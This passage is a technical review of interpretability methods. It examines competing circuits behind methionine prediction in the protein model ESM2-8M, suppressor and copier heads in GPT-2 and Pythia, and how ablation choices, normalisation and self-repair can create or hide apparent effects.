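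L6H8 also puts nearly all of its attention on BOS when the first residue is masked, so its output is already close to the maximum it can get from that position. Activations from another sequence can restore that output if it is missing, but they can't raise it far above its normal level.

The test is still useful evidence against gating of L6H8 in the repeats, but the change in methionine's logit gap would be more informative than the number of recoveries. A change near zero would mean that the head was already working normally. A large rise without a recovery would mean that the transplant added signal, but not enough.

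Multiplying L6H8's output by a factor $\alpha$ greater than one would test the effect of strength directly. Suppose the head adds $d_M$ to methionine's logit and $d_R$ to that of its strongest rival. If later components don't react to the change, methionine overtakes this rival when

$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{|\text{gap}|}{d_M - d_R}$$

If methionine trails alanine by 2 and L6H8 adds 4 to methionine and nothing to alanine, multiplying the head's output by more than 1.5 is enough for methionine to win. If the head adds only 1, the factor must exceed 3. Under this formula, a large enough factor will make methionine win for any head that favours it over its rival, so a win alone would prove little. The factor required would show how strong the competition is. A factor only slightly above one would also undermine the claim that circuit strength doesn't determine the outcome.

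Experiments of this kind have changed which circuit wins in text models. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) studied GPT-2 and Pythia on prompts containing a false statement that contradicted a fact the model had learned. Multiplying a few attention weights by five raised the share of cases in which the learned fact won from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 and from 30% to 50% in Pythia. The factor of five came from a search over 2, 5, 10 and 100.

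*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) scaled the output of single heads instead. Scaling down a head that promoted memorised answers switched more than 80% of predictions to the answer given in the prompt, but promoting the memorised answer was harder. Testing only one direction could therefore give a misleading estimate of how much a head matters, so a scaling test on L6H8 should include factors both above and below one.

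### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Jedryszek and Crook calculated the 41% from logits, so the easiest check is to compare the logits of methionine and its rivals separately in the same runs, with no new intervention. Under pure outvoting, only the rivals' logits should differ between the full model and the isolated circuit. If methionine's logit is higher in isolation, measuring L6H8's attention to BOS and its contribution to methionine would help distinguish direct suppression from gating. Because silencing eight modules probably changes the final normalisation, the comparison should centre the logits and reuse the full model's scaling factor.

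A more direct experiment would run the isolated circuit with the mask at an internal position, but give L6H8 the query it forms there in the full model. If methionine's rate dropped from 41% to near zero, the changed query would explain most of the isolation result. If the rate stayed near 41%, removing competitors would be the better explanation. The experiment would also need to use the BOS key from the full model, because silencing the other modules may change that too.

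Comparing the circuit with other subnetworks would show whether the 41% is unusual. Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test compares a proposed circuit with 100 random ones, each built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it reaches a set size. The proposed circuit passes if they can conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. The circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small did better than random circuits that were 90% as large as the whole model. But none of the four circuits they tested from trained models matched its full model closely enough to pass a stricter equivalence test.

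ESM2-8M has only 495 possible sets of four modules from its twelve, so an experimenter could test them all instead of sampling. The experimenter could then compare the sets that reliably predict methionine at the first position. If these sets predict it at internal positions only when they lack attention in the early layers, the likely cause would be the loss of positional information. If sets with working early attention also predict it there, missing competitors would become a more plausible explanation.

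Testing whole modules may still overstate how well the circuit performs. Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated circuits for a copying task by keeping either only the selected connections or every outgoing connection from any component that had a selected one. The looser version raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Jedryszek and Crook's isolation test resembles the looser version because it keeps all of layer 6's attention, which includes nineteen heads besides L6H8. Some of those heads may support methionine, and others may support its rivals, even in the supposedly isolated circuit.

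How the missing modules are replaced is also worth checking. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the name-task circuit scored lower when activations in the rest of the model were replaced with activations from other prompts than when they were replaced with averages.

Restoring the silenced modules one at a time would come closest to identifying a competitor. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) uses a related procedure that holds a set of attention heads at their averages, then restores them cumulatively from the early layers to the late ones. For ESM2-8M, the experimenter would start from the isolated circuit at an internal position and restore each of the eight modules separately. A module would be a candidate if restoring it lowered methionine's rate from 41% towards zero. Its effects on the two logits and on L6H8's query would show whether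 it raises the competing logit, lowers methionine's directly, or acts as a gate.

Restoring modules one at a time could miss some that work only together, but eight modules have only 256 combinations, so the experimenter could test them all. The experimenter could then split any module that mattered into its heads or neurons.

Jedryszek and Crook say the most immediate open question is which circuits compete at internal positions. For the repetitive sequences, one candidate is the induction heads found in larger protein models. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million) fill in a masked residue when its segment occurs twice in a protein. They found that induction heads attend from the mask to the matching residue in the other copy and raise that residue's score.

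In a chain of alanines, such a head would almost always read alanine, which could explain why alanine's logit rises with the length of the chain. Nobody has shown that ESM2-8M has these heads. Even if it does, they may not explain why other residues outscore methionine at internal positions of ordinary proteins, where there is often no second copy to read.

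## Removing a named competitor

When eight of ESM2-8M's twelve modules were silenced, methionine became the top prediction at many internal positions, but this didn't show which module had been suppressing methionine, or how. Researchers can learn more by removing one component whose function they already know. If a head lowers the logit of whatever word it attends to, removing it should raise that word's logit, leave most other words' logits about the same, and have little effect in texts where no such word occurs. Any of these predictions could be wrong. Researchers can't make comparable predictions about an unidentified group of modules, so many different results of removing it would look like competition.

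### Gating and direct suppression in the name task

The best-studied competitors come from the name task, in which GPT-2 Small must answer "Mary" rather than the repeated name, "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Across 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, and that name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's.

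The heads find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Name movers do the last step by copying whichever name they attend to, so they would also promote John if they attended to him. Four S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) largely prevent this. They attend to the second "John" and write a signal that reduces the name movers' attention to John by changing their queries.

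Wang and colleagues established this upstream gating by path patching. They ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, saved each head's output, and patched it into the original run only along the paths to the name movers' queries. Patching each of four heads this way substantially reduced Mary's lead. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention away from Mary and towards John.

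The gating signal encodes both the repeated name and its position in the sentence, but the position matters more. Wang and colleagues patched the heads that supply the signal, using sentences in which the name's position was changed. This reduced Mary's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads. The gate therefore mainly steers the name movers away from a position in the sentence, whatever word is there.

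Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as the name movers do, but directly lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers. When they patched the path from either head to the logits, Mary's lead grew. The patched path still ran through later MLPs, which could have contributed to this result. As a check, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. In 98% of cases, that name was among the five words whose logits fell most, compared with 12% for an average head.

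The token that a direct suppressor lowers may still be the model's top prediction. Mary is the top name even with the negative name movers in place, and removing them widens her lead. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit its loss when its favoured answer is wrong. Similarly, a component that lowers methionine's logit in ESM2-8M might be active at the first position, where methionine is usually the top prediction, so a search confined to internal positions could miss it.

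If the circuit discards names that occur twice, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The correct name's average lead fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

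Their account of the task is also incomplete. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, it kept 87% of the full model's lead. But they also used a greedy search to find sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 on the same scale. Xu's results for Pythia's name movers suggest that the heads' roles may not carry over to other models.

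### How copy suppression works

Head 10.7 is the same head that McDougall and colleagues call L10H7 and studied on ordinary web text. They argue that lowering "Mary" is one instance of a more general job, copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict a second "love".
2. The prediction is present in the residual stream at the current position, where L10H7 forms its query. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
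3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". The correct word, "war", moves up even if the head does nothing to its logit.

Steps 2 and 3 can be tested from the model's weights. For step 2, McDougall and colleagues took each word in the vocabulary, built a query from the vector that would predict it, and compared that query with the keys for all the words. The best match was the same word in 95.72% of cases. The match was weaker when they built the query from the word's ordinary input representation, which suggests that the head responds to words that the model is predicting. This comparison matters because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to read words in and to score them at the output, so a head that simply matches similar vectors could also have produced the first result.

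For step 3, they calculated which logits the head would change if it attended to a single word. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that word's logit was among the ten lowered most. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was also among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

Their headline result is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of L10H7's behaviour. To measure this, they stripped the head of everything except the proposed mechanism. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, as measured by the logit lens, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended word. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

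$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{stripped head}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

If replacing the head's direct effect on the output with an average shifts the predictions by 0.100, using the stripped-down head instead would shift them by only 0.023. The 76.9% is therefore a share of the head's influence on the output, not of the words it suppresses or the texts in which it is active.

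Restricting only where the head reads from preserved 95.2% of its effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. Most of what the description misses therefore concerns the head's output. The description was more accurate where the head mattered most, explaining 88.1% of its effect in the 1% of cases where ablation changed the predictions most. McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

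Copy suppression could not cancel the main methionine signal in ESM2-8M. A copy-suppressing head has to come after the components whose prediction it detects, and no attention head comes after L6H8, which produces that signal. Such a head could respond only to any weaker support for methionine from earlier layers.

The mechanism also complicates ablation, because a suppressor has nothing to suppress once an experimenter removes the copier. This is one source of self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablation.

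### Removing the heads that copy the wrong name

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines copying and suppression at a stage of training when they are out of balance. The study used Pythia, a family of text models released with copies saved throughout training. Early in training, these models score John above Mary in the name task. The 160-million-parameter model does worst at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it chooses the right name in 31.7% of cases and Mary's logit averages 0.753 below John's. By the end of training, Mary's logit averages 3.790 above John's.

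The model's loss on a fixed sample of text falls steadily over the same period, so the dip doesn't reflect a general decline. Accuracy also fell below half in nine other runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, which suggests the dip isn't an accident of one training run. However, the model's top prediction at the low point is neither name in almost 99% of cases, so the figures show which of the two names it ranks higher rather than what it would write.

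To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each of the model's 144 heads, one at a time. They kept the 21 heads whose replacement raised both the correct name's probability and its lead over two other names, the repeated one and one that doesn't occur in the prompt. They fixed this set before measuring its effect on new prompts with different names and sentence templates.

The choice of replacement matters because the heads' outputs promote particular names. Suppose the correct answer is Mary, but a head adds 2 to John's logit. If an experimenter replaces the head's output with one from a prompt where it adds 2 to Mary's logit, John's logit falls by 2 and Mary's rises by 2, so the logit difference improves by 4. Only half of that improvement comes from removing the harmful contribution, and the other half comes from inserting the correct answer. An output from a prompt about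 Alice would avoid helping Mary, but it would raise Alice's logit and so introduce a new competitor.

Dahiya and Blondin instead used a control mean, which is each head's output at the end of the sentence, averaged over many prompts with different names, both name orders, and no repeated name. Because the mean doesn't come from a single prompt, it doesn't insert one particular rival. It can still preserve what the outputs have in common, such as a general push towards names, which zeroing the heads would remove.

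Replacing all 21 heads in this way improved the logit difference by 0.804, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.13. This figure and the −0.753 come from different prompts, so adding them doesn't show that the two names end up about level. In a later test with other prompts, the same replacement improved the difference by 1.092. That test also compared the chosen heads with 200 sets of heads from the same layers with similar attention patterns and output sizes. None of those sets improved the difference by more than 0.056.

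The effect was smaller in the other models: 0.285 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.381 in the one-billion-parameter model. In a separately trained 160-million-parameter model it was 0.180, and one of the 200 comparison sets had almost as large an effect as the chosen heads. The evidence for a distinct set of harmful heads is therefore strongest in the original 160-million-parameter model.

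Improving Mary's position relative to John's doesn't show that the heads copy names, because they might lower Mary, or raise John for some reason unrelated to the word they read. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had another name there. They left the second "John" and the rest of the model unchanged. John's logit fell by 2.03 and the other name's rose by 2.26, as one would expect if the heads copy the name they read.

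A second possibility was that the model detects when two names match and gives the repeated name's logit an extra boost. Dahiya and Blondin measured a name's logit when the name appeared in neither subject position, only the first, only the second, or both. In this comparison, which is also used for redundant safeguards, an extra boost would produce a positive interaction. The interaction was −1.052, so two mentions raised the name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because a head must divide a fixed amount of attention between the two mentions.

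The effect of a removal can also reverse as the rest of the model changes. Dahiya and Blondin found that disrupting the residual stream at the second "John" improved the logit difference by about 0.95 early in training but worsened it by 4.12 at the end. The information there mostly helps the wrong name at first, but the mature model needs it to identify the name to reject. The 21 copying heads they studied also changed and eventually helped the correct answer.

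### Adding a suppressor to a model that lacks one

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the component that corrects the preference. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, they replaced each attention head's output with its average and chose the head whose replacement hurt performance most. That head, L8H9, directs 93.4% of its attention from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and writes a vector that lowers John's logit.

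At the low point, the same head gives the second "John" 0.9% of its attention, and its direct effect on John's logit is close to zero. A thousand steps later, when the model has begun to recover, the head's attention to that position has risen to 84.9%.

Replacing L8H9 in the mature model reduced the logit difference by 2.66, from 3.790 to 1.131. The model still preferred the correct name in 78% of cases, so the head isn't solely responsible. In the other 22%, the preference for the repeated name prevailed after the replacement. The 2.66 may be slightly inflated, because Dahiya and Blondin chose the head for having the largest effect. It also isn't directly comparable with the 0.804, because the average used here covers all token positions in the test prompts, not just the end of separate control prompts.

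They then did the reverse, copying the mature head's learned parameters into the same head of the early model and letting the model run normally. The head computed its own output from the early model's activations, so nothing from a finished prediction entered the network. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, and the correct name had the higher logit in 68.7% of cases.

| Model size | Early model | Early model with the mature head | Mature model | Mature model with the head replaced |
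|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | +1.131 |
| 410 million | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | +1.337 |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | +1.634 |

Removing a head measures how much the finished model depends on it, but may understate the head's importance if other components do the same work. Adding the head to a model that lacks its function tests whether it can perform that function in a different network. Mueller recommends combining the two tests.

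Adding the head and removing it are both worth doing, because neither result alone is a good measure of the head's importance. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the head improved the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it reduced the difference by only 1.76. Other components in the mature model may also suppress the repeated name, or the early model may have more harmful copying to correct. In the smallest model, removal had the larger effect (2.66, against 1.60 for addition), possibly because the mature head works together with components that the early model hasn't yet developed.

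The benefit of transplanting mature parameters into the early model depends on which heads they come from. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight random heads at once, excluding the suppressor and the strongest supporters of the correct name, they closed at most 10.7% of the gap between the early and mature models. Transplanting L8H9 alone closed 35.3% of the gap in the smallest model, and transplanting its counterpart in the 410-million-parameter model closed 67.9%. Adding the eight heads that most strongly write the correct name raised recovery in the larger model to 88.1%, so recovery depends on promoting Mary as well as suppressing John.

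Multiplying the immature head's output by sixteen at the low point improved the logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535, so the immature head isn't just a weaker version of the mature one. The head still had to learn where to attend and what to write. A similar scaling test on a suspected competitor in ESM2-8M could show whether the component does the right thing weakly or does something else.

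These experiments do not show how much of L8H9's effect is direct. Its output lowers John's logit directly, but the head attends to the second "John", as the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 do. Replacing or transplanting it also changes the input to the last three layers, so part of its effect could come from gating heads there. Patching only its direct path to the logits would separate the two contributions.

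Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 training runs and OLMo, but they don't claim that all of these use the same circuit. The mature suppressor was a different head in each GPT-2 run, and both heads were inactive early in training. They can't explain why copying develops first. A suppressor may be useful only once there is something to suppress.

### When a learned fact conflicts with the prompt

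Suppression also matters when a prompt contradicts something the model has learned. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment described earlier, in which multiplying a few attention weights made GPT-2 favor learned facts more. The prompts had the form "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The experiment strengthened L10H7 and L11H10, the same two heads that act as negative name movers. According to the paper, these heads help "Apple" mainly by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit.

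In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick described a similar conflict in which some heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the answer in the prompt. We can't tell which of the two descriptions is correct just by seeing which answer wins.

If the heads do work by suppression, they might target false statements or any word the model is about to copy. A prompt containing the true answer can distinguish these possibilities. After "iPhone was developed by Apple", a copy suppressor should suppress "Apple", but a head that targets falsehoods should not. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), Campregher, Chen and colleagues re-examined the earlier work. They agreed that some heads favour the learned fact, but found that strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. They concluded that the heads perform general copy suppression rather than selectively rejecting false information. The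 heads' behaviour also varied with the subject of the prompt, so a head identified with one kind of fact may not act as a competitor for another.

An instruction can also make a model avoid an answer it knows. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), an early paper on this, studied Llama 2 chat models that were told to complete a factual statement without using the correct answer. It found that about 35 of more than 1,000 components were enough to produce the suppression, and that many of these relied on faulty heuristics.

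*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) examines a related problem in eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model should name some city other than Madrid. Depending on the model, it repeated its original answer on an average of 37% to 71% of the questions it had answered correctly without the negation. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

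To see what happens when negation succeeds, Yoon and colleagues compared the residual stream at the end of each question with and without the negation. In the middle layers of Gemma 3-12B-IT, the difference had much the same direction across questions. Subtracting this direction from the negated question's residual stream restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The experimenters removed a signal instead of a component, but the signal's role was specific enough to predict which answer should return.

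The signal seems to work partly by gating. Under negation, several later heads attend less to "Spain" and so give less support to "Madrid". Restoring what these heads read from "Spain" made "Madrid" more likely again. Some MLP neurons also promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris", which is closer to outvoting. Subtracting the signal reverses both changes, so we can't tell from the 48.6% how much each one contributes. Yoon and colleagues call the weakened retrieval "suppression", although it differs from the direct lowering of a logit that McDougall and colleagues describe.

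### Character counting and suppression without removal

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about letter counting in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, but they don't remove the components they hold responsible. They gave prompts such as "The number of 'p's in apple is" to versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On 10,000 prompts with correct answers split evenly between one, two and three, most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers roughly evenly.

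The correct count was still present inside the models. Datta and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read it from the residual stream. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even on words they hadn't seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some information may be lost before it reaches that position.

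Datta and colleagues conclude that "negative circuits" in the last layers suppress the correct answer. Their main evidence is a logit-lens measure, the probability of the answer that the model finally gives minus the probability of the correct one:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{observed}) - P(\text{correct})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the last layer's attention and 8 at the last MLP. In Llama 3.2-3B, nearly all of the late increase, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP.

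The gap between the probabilities of a wrong answer and the correct one can grow without suppression. Suppose the last MLP raises the probability of the wrong answer, "1", from 12% to 45% and that of the correct answer, "2", from 10% to 20%. The gap grows from 2 to 25 points, even though the correct answer has become twice as likely. This would be outvoting, or just a default answer appearing late.

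Some of the increase also comes from the choice of examples. Datta and colleagues calculated the gap only for prompts that the model answered wrongly, so the model's final output always gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. In earlier layers, where neither number may be likely yet, the gap can be close to zero. It must then grow in later layers, whether or not any component acts against the correct answer.

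Their only intervention on individual components was activation patching. They copied activations from a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" into one with a different letter or word, and measured how much of the preference for the first prompt's answer returned. Patching one head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer worsened the result by 10% to 15%, which is some evidence that the head works against the correct count. But they used only pairs in which the model already favoured the correct count in the first prompt, whereas their logit-lens evidence comes from cases where the model failed.

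The classifiers also don't show that the model uses the count. For example, in Dahiya and Blondin's early Pythia model, a linear classifier could tell whether the second name was a repeat. Removing the direction that the classifier used lowered the model's accuracy from 31.7% to as little as 23.0%, whereas it would likely have raised accuracy if this information drove the wrong preference.

The missing experiment is to replace the last MLP's output with an average and check whether the model then gives the correct count. The average should come from prompts with balanced answers so that it doesn't favour "1". If the correct answer's own logit rises, and replacing other late components doesn't have the same effect, the case for direct suppression would be much stronger. If only the logit of "1" falls, the MLP is adding a default answer that outweighs the count. If the model still gives the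 wrong answer, the information may never have reached the end of the prompt in a usable form. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes errors on a different counting task to a similar failure of routing.

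## When the ablation itself creates or hides the effect

An ablation changes more than the contribution of the component it removes. The replacement value can carry information, the final normalisation rescales what remains, and later components respond to their changed inputs. These side effects can make a token the top prediction when nothing was suppressing it, or keep it from becoming the top prediction after its suppressor is removed. They matter for the methionine circuit because Jedryszek and Crook zeroed eight modules at once in their isolation test, which ranked methionine first at 41% of internal positions.

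### What the replacement value adds

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways a replacement can change the output. Deletion removes information about the input from what later layers receive. Spoofing gives those layers false information, so they may treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

If replacing a head's output at an internal position makes methionine the top prediction, the replacement may have removed information about nearby residues that favoured another amino acid. Or the replacement may resemble what the head outputs when the mask is at the first position, so L6H8 behaves as though the mask were there. Only the first case would be evidence of a competitor.

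The common replacements answer different questions:

| Replacement | What later layers receive | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the component, which may never happen in the intact model | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | Its average output over many inputs | How much does its response to this particular input matter? |
| Resample | Its output on another input, chosen at random | What happens if it responds to the wrong input? |
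| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input that differs in one respect | How much does that one difference matter? |
| Optimal | The constant that disturbs the model's predictions least | How well could the model do without information from this component? |

Li and Janson proposed the last of these. For a component $A$ in a model $M$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, A = a),\; M(x)\big)$$

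where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact one. In practice, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In theory, the optimal constant never does more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zeros and means are themselves constants, and the damage from resampling is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Since every one of these methods removes all information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

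The extra damage was large in GPT-2 Small on the name task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the zeros. Zero ablation also ranked the components differently from counterfactual ablation, which swaps in names from a matched prompt. The correlation between those two rankings was 0.590, compared with 0.907 between optimal and counterfactual ablation.

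Zero ablation can also make a circuit look larger than it is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. This is probably because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt later ones that matter. The three MLPs in the most common methionine circuit may be there partly for this reason. They might carry information that L6H8 needs, or only keep its inputs within the range it can use.

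Gentler replacements can hide competitors. Like the mean, the optimal constant preserves any suppression that is the same for every protein, because keeping it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Only zero ablation would reveal such a competitor. Mean ablation can also miss suppression that varies. If a component subtracts 6 from methionine's logit in half of the proteins and nothing in the others, mean ablation would raise the logit by 3 in the first half and lower it by 3 in the second, so the average over all proteins wouldn't change.

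A result that appears under zero ablation but not under mean ablation could therefore reflect constant suppression or an artefact of the zeros. Using an average over inputs where the suspected competitor is inactive, as in Dahiya and Blondin's control mean, can help distinguish the two. For ESM2-8M, the obvious source is runs with the first residue masked, since the model usually predicts methionine there. But if the component helps signal the first position, its average from those runs would insert that signal and could bring methionine back by spoofing.

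### Right answers from pathways the model doesn't use

Patching can also take a model outside its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that common interventions often produce internal activations unlike any that real inputs produce. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it switches on a pathway that never operates on real inputs and that pathway produces the expected answer. Grant and colleagues adapted a training loss that makes such cases less likely by keeping the altered activations closer to natural ones.

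The two cases are hard to tell apart in a real model because nobody knows which interventions worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) got around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The planted units stay off for every prompt in the test set, but an intervention can switch them on by pushing activations beyond their usual range. In one task, the prompt is "The king from Paris said that", and the intervention should make the model continue with "she" instead of "he". If "she" becomes more likely than "he" only while the planted units are active, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

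An experimenter might check an intervention by measuring how far the altered vector lies from natural ones. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than guessing at detecting interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Their AUROC, the chance that a measure scores a random success of this kind above a random genuine one, was between 0.21 and 0.46, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Vectors that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to the natural ones, so a vector can look natural and still work through the wrong mechanism.

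Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They reran the intervention while restricting each later MLP neuron to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{lead} - \text{lead with restricted neurons})}{\text{typical lead in natural runs}}$$

The hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) score is high when an answer depends on abnormally firing neurons, because restricting those neurons removes the answer's lead. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism is natural.

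In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the share reached about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement. In that test, an algorithm searched for an intervention that worked, and Liu and Chen barred it from using the directions that normally carry the signal. The risk is probably greatest when an experimenter optimises an intervention until it succeeds. Copying L6H8's query from one run to another involves no such search, so it is less of a concern than silencing eight modules.

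The same check would suit the isolated methionine circuit. The experimenter would restrict the neurons in its three MLPs to the values they take in intact runs where methionine wins. If methionine's rate at internal positions then fell well below 41%, much of the isolation result would depend on activity that the full model doesn't produce.

### Normalisation and default biases

The final normalisation can turn a supporter into an apparent suppressor. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect for a head with nothing after it except the normalisation:

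$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the final divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning its direct contribution to the token's logit.

Suppose the token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which is then multiplied by $S/S'$. If the divisor doesn't change, the logit falls by 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit becomes 9.69, a fall of only 0.31. If the ratio is 1.1, the logit rises to 10.45, even though the head's contribution was positive.

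Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. A head that strongly supports the correct token usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual vector, so removing it shortens the vector and the model divides it by a smaller number. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token.

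When many components are removed, rescaling can even change which token wins. It multiplies the components' contributions but not the constants $b_t$ that the model adds to the logits afterwards. Suppose these constants favour leucine over methionine by 1, while the components favour methionine by 0.6, so leucine wins by 0.4. An experimenter removes several components that contribute equally to both tokens, and the divisor halves. Methionine's advantage from the remaining components doubles to 1.2, so methionine now wins by 0.2. The ablation appears to have removed components that competed with methionine, though none of them favoured leucine.

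If an ablation leaves very little evidence for any token, the constants alone may determine the top prediction. One extra run of ESM2-8M, with all twelve modules silenced, would measure this default. The masked position would then hold at most the mask token's own embedding, which is the same wherever the mask is. The logit gap would show how strongly this default favours or disfavours methionine.

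The usual remedy is to keep the intact run's divisor, and Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation. In the leucine example, keeping the old divisor leaves leucine ahead by 0.4, which shows that rescaling caused the change. But fixing the final divisor doesn't correct the normalisation inside the network. Earlier layers also rescale their inputs, so the few outputs left in an isolated circuit make up a larger share of L6H8's input than in the full model.

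### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, causes backup heads to take over from ablated name movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

One experiment compared each layer's direct effect on the predicted token's logit with its total effect, which is how far the logit falls after ablating the layer and letting the rest of the network respond. The total effect should usually be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also damage later layers. On 1,209 factual prompts, however, the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect.

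To see why, McGrath and colleagues replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the predicted token. Late MLPs, which often lower that token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

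Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the part of the change in the logit that the ablated head's own direct effect doesn't explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and its replacement adds roughly zero, $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network made up for 60% of the head's lost contribution.

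Rushing and Nanda applied this to individual heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. The same head could have almost no compensation on one token and far too much on the next, so an average over many inputs can hide both. Some of the self-repair comes from normalisation rather than later components. Normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat that figure as a rough indication.

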